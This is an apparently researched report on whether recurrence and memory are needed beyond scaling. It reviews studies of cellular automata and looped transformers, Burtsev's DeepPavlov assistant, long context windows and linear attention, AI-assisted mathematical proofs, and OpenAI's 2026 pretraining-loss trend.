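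Other rules may have no general shortcut. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) points to Rule 110, which can carry out any computation given enough space and time, and to proofs that many prediction problems for cellular automata are P-complete. Computer scientists believe that parallel computation cannot greatly speed up such problems. These proofs concern how the work grows with the number of steps, so they don't show that a transformer must fail at four steps. A wide enough network could in principle build the 131,072-entry table for a four-step jump. The failures in *Beyond Memorization* show what the models learned in training, which may be much less than their layers could compute.

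Liu and colleagues show that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can keep following some finite-state machines as the input grows, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The smallest of these machines have 60 states. *Beyond Memorization* tests one such case, in which the model has to keep a running product of elements from a mathematical group. The ordinary transformer and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer, while ARMT and the LSTM needed only one or two.

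The LSTM did very well on the group task, although it had failed to predict even the second row of a cellular automaton. The researchers attribute that failure to the limited capacity of its hidden state. Another likely reason is that the LSTM takes a step only when it reads a token. In the group task, each token brings one step of the problem, but in the automaton task the remaining steps come after the input ends, so recurrence over the input doesn't help with them.

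Shortcuts are also fragile. Liu and colleagues' transformers became less accurate when tested on sequences longer than those in training, or on sequences with an unusual number of 1s. LSTMs remained perfectly accurate, as did transformers trained to write out each state. This fragility is a better argument for recurrence than the depth limit is, because it applies even where a shallow solution exists.

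### Do small models tell us about large ones?

The networks in these studies are tiny and trained only on cellular automata. Large language models have many more layers and are trained on a vast range of text, so a limit of two or three rows may not apply to them.

*Beyond Memorization* presents the cellular automaton task as a game. Friends sit round a table, and whether each one raises a hand depends on what they and their neighbours did in the previous round. With seven friends, three-cell rules and five rounds to learn from, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the next round correctly 72% of the time and the fourth round ahead 69% of the time. Llama 3.3 and the smaller of two Nemotron models did no better than guessing that nothing changes. With twenty friends and five-cell rules, no model reached 10%.

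This is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that size is not enough. They used another language model to extract the answers, and it was correct only about 80% of the time, so 72% may be close to the highest possible score. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini's accuracy, unlike that of the small transformers, hardly fell between one round and four. In the harder game the models already failed at the next round, so the problem was finding or applying the rule at all, not the length of the chain.

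Some questions may also have had no single correct answer. *Beyond Memorization* notes that many of its automaton examples leave out some patterns, so nobody could recover the full rule from them. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), which tests two-layer transformers on unseen rules, keeps only examples in which every pattern appears before the model has to make a prediction.

### Looped and recurrent transformers in 2026

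Other groups have since studied looped transformers, which pass their state through the same layers several times. The clearest successes are on tasks where each pass can do one step of the problem.

Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, trained looped transformers on Rule 30, with one pass through a shared block for each new row. Training covered 1 to 12 steps and scored only the final row. A plain loop stayed accurate for 18 to 31 steps, depending on the run, and got no rows right at step 60. Kavuncu and Hafez then changed one number so that only 90% of the running state carried over from each pass to the next. The same network, with fewer than 50,000 parameters, got 99.6% of rows right at step 60. The decay shrinks small errors before they build up.

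This is far beyond the four rows in *Beyond Memorization*, but the rule was always Rule 30, so the model never had to infer it. Applying a familiar rule many times seems to be easy for a looped transformer, but inferring a new rule and then applying it repeatedly without writing anything down is harder.

Kavuncu and Hafez also tested how well their models recalled earlier rows after up to 20 steps. Adding gates, which control what the network keeps, raised exact recall from 54% of rows to about 70%. A design that stored every earlier state recalled only 32% exactly, partly because it was hard to train.

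*Universal Transformers Need Memory* (Sapunov, 2026) provides the most direct outside support for Burtsev's memory tokens. Sapunov added them to a looped transformer and tested it on very hard Sudoku puzzles. The model solved 2.5% of puzzles without memory tokens and 57.4% with eight. Increasing the number of tokens from eight to 64 reduced the average number of loops from 11.6 to 8.3, though accuracy fell slightly. Sapunov notes, however, that other looped designs solve Sudoku without memory tokens. One of them solved 87.4% of unseen puzzles after training on only 1,000, while his own model solved 6 to 8%.

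The benefit of looping also depends on the task. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained a looped model to determine whether a path connects two points in a network, using paths of up to five links. The model then handled eight links perfectly, while an ordinary transformer did no better than chance. Looping is unusually well suited to this task because Chen had restricted attention so that information could move only one link per loop. On nested logical expressions and on family relationships described in text, the looped model came within two points of ordinary transformers with four to six times as many parameters, but did not beat them.

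Two of Chen's findings seem to conflict with Burtsev's results. A looped model with ACT learned to stop too early and failed on long paths. Scoring the model at every loop also made it worse, although training on intermediate rows had greatly helped Burtsev's transformers. The second conflict is probably only apparent. Chen's model learned to guess from superficial clues because it had to give the final answer at every loop, before it could compute it, whereas the correct next row was something Burtsev's models could work out.

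*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) likewise reports that looping lets transformers combine facts in ways that are difficult for ordinary ones. It also cites an earlier finding that looping favours reasoning in language models but makes them somewhat worse at memorising facts and predicting text.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loop the Loopies!* that looping a general language model four times makes training take about four times as much compute. A looped model with 2.6 billion parameters should therefore be compared with an ordinary one of about 10 billion, and using the compute for more parameters has usually worked better. If more parameters do as well as loops for the same compute, scaling is still a good substitute for recurrence, which would weaken the sixth premise, that scaling cannot supply what is missing.

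Gao and colleagues report an exception. Their 20-billion-parameter model runs each layer twice and clearly outperforms an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model that took about the same time to train on the same hardware. By a rough count, the looped model could do 42% more arithmetic in that time because it used memory more efficiently. Two passes per layer is also far from the open-ended recurrence that long chains of reasoning might need.

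Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Recurrent Transformer*, avoid most of the extra computation when the model is answering. Their design takes a vector the network computed for one token and feeds it into the layers that process the next. At 2.1 billion parameters and equal training compute, this slightly reduced the bits needed to encode each byte of text, from 0.699 to 0.695, and the design also improved on the ordinary transformer at other sizes and amounts of training compute. After reinforcement learning on school-level maths problems, a recurrent model solved 14% at the first attempt, against 7% for an ordinary transformer. Huang and colleagues have not yet tried the design at the size of commercial models.

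## What systems in use show about the argument

Researchers can test one added part at a time in a small network, but a working assistant combines many parts. Burtsev helped build such an assistant before he published most of his research on memory.

### Burtsev's modular assistant

*DeepPavlov Product Roadmap* (Kornev, Burtsev and Ignatov, 2020) describes three pieces of software. Library supplies models that each do one job, such as finding the names in a sentence. Dream is a set of conversational skills and demonstration assistants that use them. Agent is the dialogue manager, which controls what runs and what the user sees.

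Suppose someone asks who wrote *Emma*. Annotators first label the message. One marks "Emma" as a name, another links it to an entry in Wikidata (ideally the novel, not a film), and others detect emotion or intent. A skill selector then chooses which skills to run. The skill for factual questions can look up the author in Wikidata, while the book skill follows a loose script for chatting about books. Finally, a response selector picks one of their replies.

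With this design, developers can improve one skill without retraining the rest. But errors can accumulate here too, since a skill that relies on a link to the wrong *Emma* will probably give a wrong answer.

The team entered a version of Dream in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's university contest to build a chatbot that people would happily talk to for 20 minutes. Burtsev said in *Where the world of neural networks is heading* that 350 teams applied for about ten places. The bot held about 100,000 conversations with people in the United States and ended with a rating of about 3.35 to 3.4 out of 5, which he considered quite good. It reached the semi-finals but not the final. He gave no score for a version without Wikidata or without the selectors, so it's unclear from the rating how much the modular design contributed.

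A few months after GPT-3 came out, Kornev and his co-authors drew a lesson about scaling from the contest, writing that managing a meaningful dialogue "can't be solved with generative models alone". This claim has not held up for conversation, because today's chatbots talk fluently about almost anything without a separate skill for discussing books or a response selector.

By 2023 the project's emphasis had changed. *DeepPavlov dream* (Zharikova, Kornev and colleagues, 2023), which lists Burtsev among its eleven authors, presents the project as a platform for building "generative AI assistants", still with a dialogue manager and a library of components. A large language model fits easily into such a pipeline as one more skill, whose reply the response selector can accept or reject.

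In Dream, a manager selected among components, which could include a language model. In most assistants as of 2026, the language model is itself the manager and determines when to search, run code or open a file.

### The 2020 forecast, part by part

Burtsev forecast that language models, knowledge graphs and reinforcement learning might come together between 2025 and 2030. He was most clearly right about reinforcement learning, a field he thought had stalled but which is now the second main stage of training language models. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that it teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things (Kaplan, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

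OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning begins. But on a general scale of capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

Burtsev had imagined using reinforcement learning to train a separate model that would steer the language model and plan for it. The laboratories instead applied reinforcement learning to the language model itself, so it plans in the text it writes.

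The knowledge graph fared worse, and few assistants depend on a built-in one. They do look things up, but mostly by searching the web or a collection of documents and using the results as ordinary text. Burtsev identified a real need, since a model's training can't contain today's news or a company's private files. But once models could process ordinary text well, there was less need to turn the world's knowledge into a graph first.

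Burtsev's assistant was also meant to work out a person's goal and plan actions. Coding agents now do this routinely in software projects. They write a plan, try something, read the error message and revise. Many can also save notes to a file and load them in a later session, which gives them a crude memory that outlasts the context window. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training makes that knowledge accessible, and the "harness", the software around the model, lets the model apply it.

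### Long windows and recurrent layers

Burtsev told Smith in 2023 that earlier transformers were like a reader who could see only the two open pages of a book. The context window has since grown to the length of several novels. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists a maximum of 1.05 million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and 1 million for Claude.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers the full million-token context window by default with the Claude 5 models. OpenAI's agent, Codex, compacts its history before it reaches 272,000 tokens, replacing old material with something shorter. Compaction is similar to Burtsev's recurrent memory and, like it, can lose a detail that matters later.

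Epoch also measured how long each model took to begin its answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, adding 10,000 tokens to a prompt of 100,000 delayed the answer by about 0.14 seconds, and adding them to a prompt of a million delayed it by 0.32 seconds. For Claude Sonnet 5, the added delay was about 0.13 seconds at either length. Full attention produces the kind of increase seen in Sol. Epoch infers that Claude relies much less on full attention, although its measurements of the larger Claude Opus 5 were noisy.

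Neither company has published the designs of these models, and timing alone can't identify what Claude uses instead. It might equally be a recurrent layer, a sliding window (each token attends only to recent ones) or sparse attention (each token attends to a selection of tokens).

Some open-weight models do use recurrence. According to Epoch, the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 have three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. In its simplest form, a linear-attention layer keeps a matrix S and updates it at each token *t*:

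Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ ⊗ kₜ

Here *k* and *v* are a key and a value computed from the token. The layer reads from S with another vector, so it never needs to revisit the earlier tokens. This update is a simpler version of the one in Burtsev's ARMT.

So a form of recurrent memory has reached large, widely used models. Burtsev's group was one of many working on such designs, and the models' use of linear attention isn't evidence that their developers took it from him. The developers kept full attention in a quarter of the layers. This cuts the quadratic part of the computation by a factor of four but doesn't remove it, and it makes sense if a fixed-size matrix takes little compute but loses details. Two newer models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash, replace the remaining full attention with sparse attention, which can still reach any part of the text. In all of these models, recurrence looks more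 like a way to save money than a missing ingredient of intelligence.

### Software, proofs and the case for scaling

The best evidence against Burtsev's doubts is what general-purpose language models have since done. In 2023 he and his co-authors cited agents that completed about 10% of realistic tasks. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a "time horizon" of 14.5 hours, according to figures from the evaluator METR in *AGI Progress Journal* (2026). METR therefore expects the model to succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that such abilities were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

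Mathematics provides even stronger evidence against the view that language models can't reason. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no practical algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximation. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

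On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

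This is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models "are not built for complex reasoning". It also shows how far correcting mistakes can offset the accumulation of errors. Without correction, a writer would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines to have even odds of getting all 17 million lines right. Claude doesn't need to be that accurate, because Lean rejects faulty steps and Claude can try again, so mistakes take time to fix but don't accumulate.

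A defender of Burtsev can cite this in support. Separate checking was one of the remedies he and his co-authors proposed in 2023, and Lean does it more strictly than any trained model could. Systems that work for hours also write long chains of reasoning, call tools and keep notes outside the network. None of this is scaling in the narrow sense. A person was also involved. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

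Some evidence suggests that a model's surroundings matter. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in AI progress on four measures and found none on the one built from the coding test WeirdML V2. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that this is because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions.

The reply is effective against the claim that a bare text predictor is enough, but weaker against the expectation that ordinary transformers will keep improving when companies train them harder and give them tools. A proof-checker, for example, adds no memory or recurrence to the network and supplies no ideas. The leading models' designs are largely unpublished, so neither side can say confidently how ordinary those transformers still are.

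Williams raises a different doubt, that a model able to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not be capable of much beyond mathematics and coding. In his example, a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics is unusual in having a perfect way to check answers, and AGI, as this report uses the term, requires competence in areas that lack one.

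### What the fall in pretraining loss can show

A more direct test of scaling would use the base model, before anyone adds reinforcement learning or tools. In November 2026 OpenAI published base-model losses for 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over the sample.

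In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis of the data, Cotra and Denain (2026), with Tom Cunningham, fit two straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that the model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year at the old rate and about 17% at the new one.

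This is good evidence that pretraining has not hit a wall. But the cause is much less clear. A common scaling law has the form

L = E + aC⁻ᵇ

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and E is a floor that no amount of computing can get below. If C grows by the same factor every year, the gap between L and E shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the loss itself falls by less and less. A sudden acceleration means that OpenAI began to add computing power much faster or that it improved something else, such as the data, the training method or the network's design.

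Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the x-axis, which would help separate these possibilities. He also mentions how much code the training data includes. Since OpenAI measured loss on code, training on more code could lower that loss without making the model better at everything else.

One undramatic explanation, from a commenter on the forum LessWrong, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used the computing power that had become available in the meantime (gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*). This is plausible, but it involves both scale and better methods, so even if gw is right, nobody can say how much each contributed.

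Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post on the figures, notes two problems with the measurement. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could have made the early decline look too flat and the factor of seven too large, but it can't explain a break in 2026.

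The same post points out that loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Models improved enormously over that period, so most of OpenAI's progress must have come from training after pretraining and from longer reasoning, rather than from better pretraining.

Epoch notes that laboratories began to use more computing power for answers, more reinforcement learning and written reasoning within the same few months. A chart of scores over time therefore can't show which of these later changes mattered most. Differences between companies help a little. The blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and asks whether each company's models sped up when it began large-scale reasoning training (nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024). Two companies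 are a very small sample, though, and each was changing other things as well.

In a note of 5 December, METR researchers propose that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). That might explain why loss broke its trend in 2026 while two broad indexes of capability did not. If so, a model's skill at predicting one token can improve at a different rate from its skill at using thousands of them.

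Only experiments that change one thing and hold the rest fixed can properly separate the causes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did this on a small scale. They combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public training data from the same years, trained a model on each combination and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. The recipes include optimisers and learning schedules as well as architecture, so the effect of architecture alone remains unknown.

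Patel and Han warn against concluding that design hardly matters. They think it mainly helped by making larger amounts of computing usable, keeping training stable and stopping memory from running out. If they are right, scale and design were not really alternatives, because much of the scaling would have been impossible without design changes.

### Is learning on the job still missing?

Current models can keep notes, but in ordinary use their weights stay fixed after training. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who co-wrote the data experiment, thinks this matters a great deal. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he pointed to the money that laboratories spend on teaching models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every piece of software before they start work. He argued that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make this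 preparation pointless, or they won't, "which means AGI is not imminent".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes closest to the opposite view. On 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he wrote that the many methods in modern AI are mostly "*harnessing* the intelligence" that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset. On this view, memory and tools can be useful, but most of a system's intelligence comes from learning to predict. Pachocki was describing how AI has progressed, not claiming that continual learning is unnecessary.

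Patel's dilemma may also leave out a middle option. A model with fixed weights can learn something from a long record of its own work, if rereading it doesn't take too long. Epoch extrapolated its timing curves to 10 million tokens, well beyond its measurements. At that length, another 10,000 tokens would add about 2.2 seconds for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 5. An agent could keep months of experience in its context if the added time stays nearly flat, but it will have to rely on summaries and outside files if the time rises as it does for Sol. However, rereading a record isn't the same as acquiring a skill. A new employee who had to consult six months of notes before every task would not seem to have learned much.
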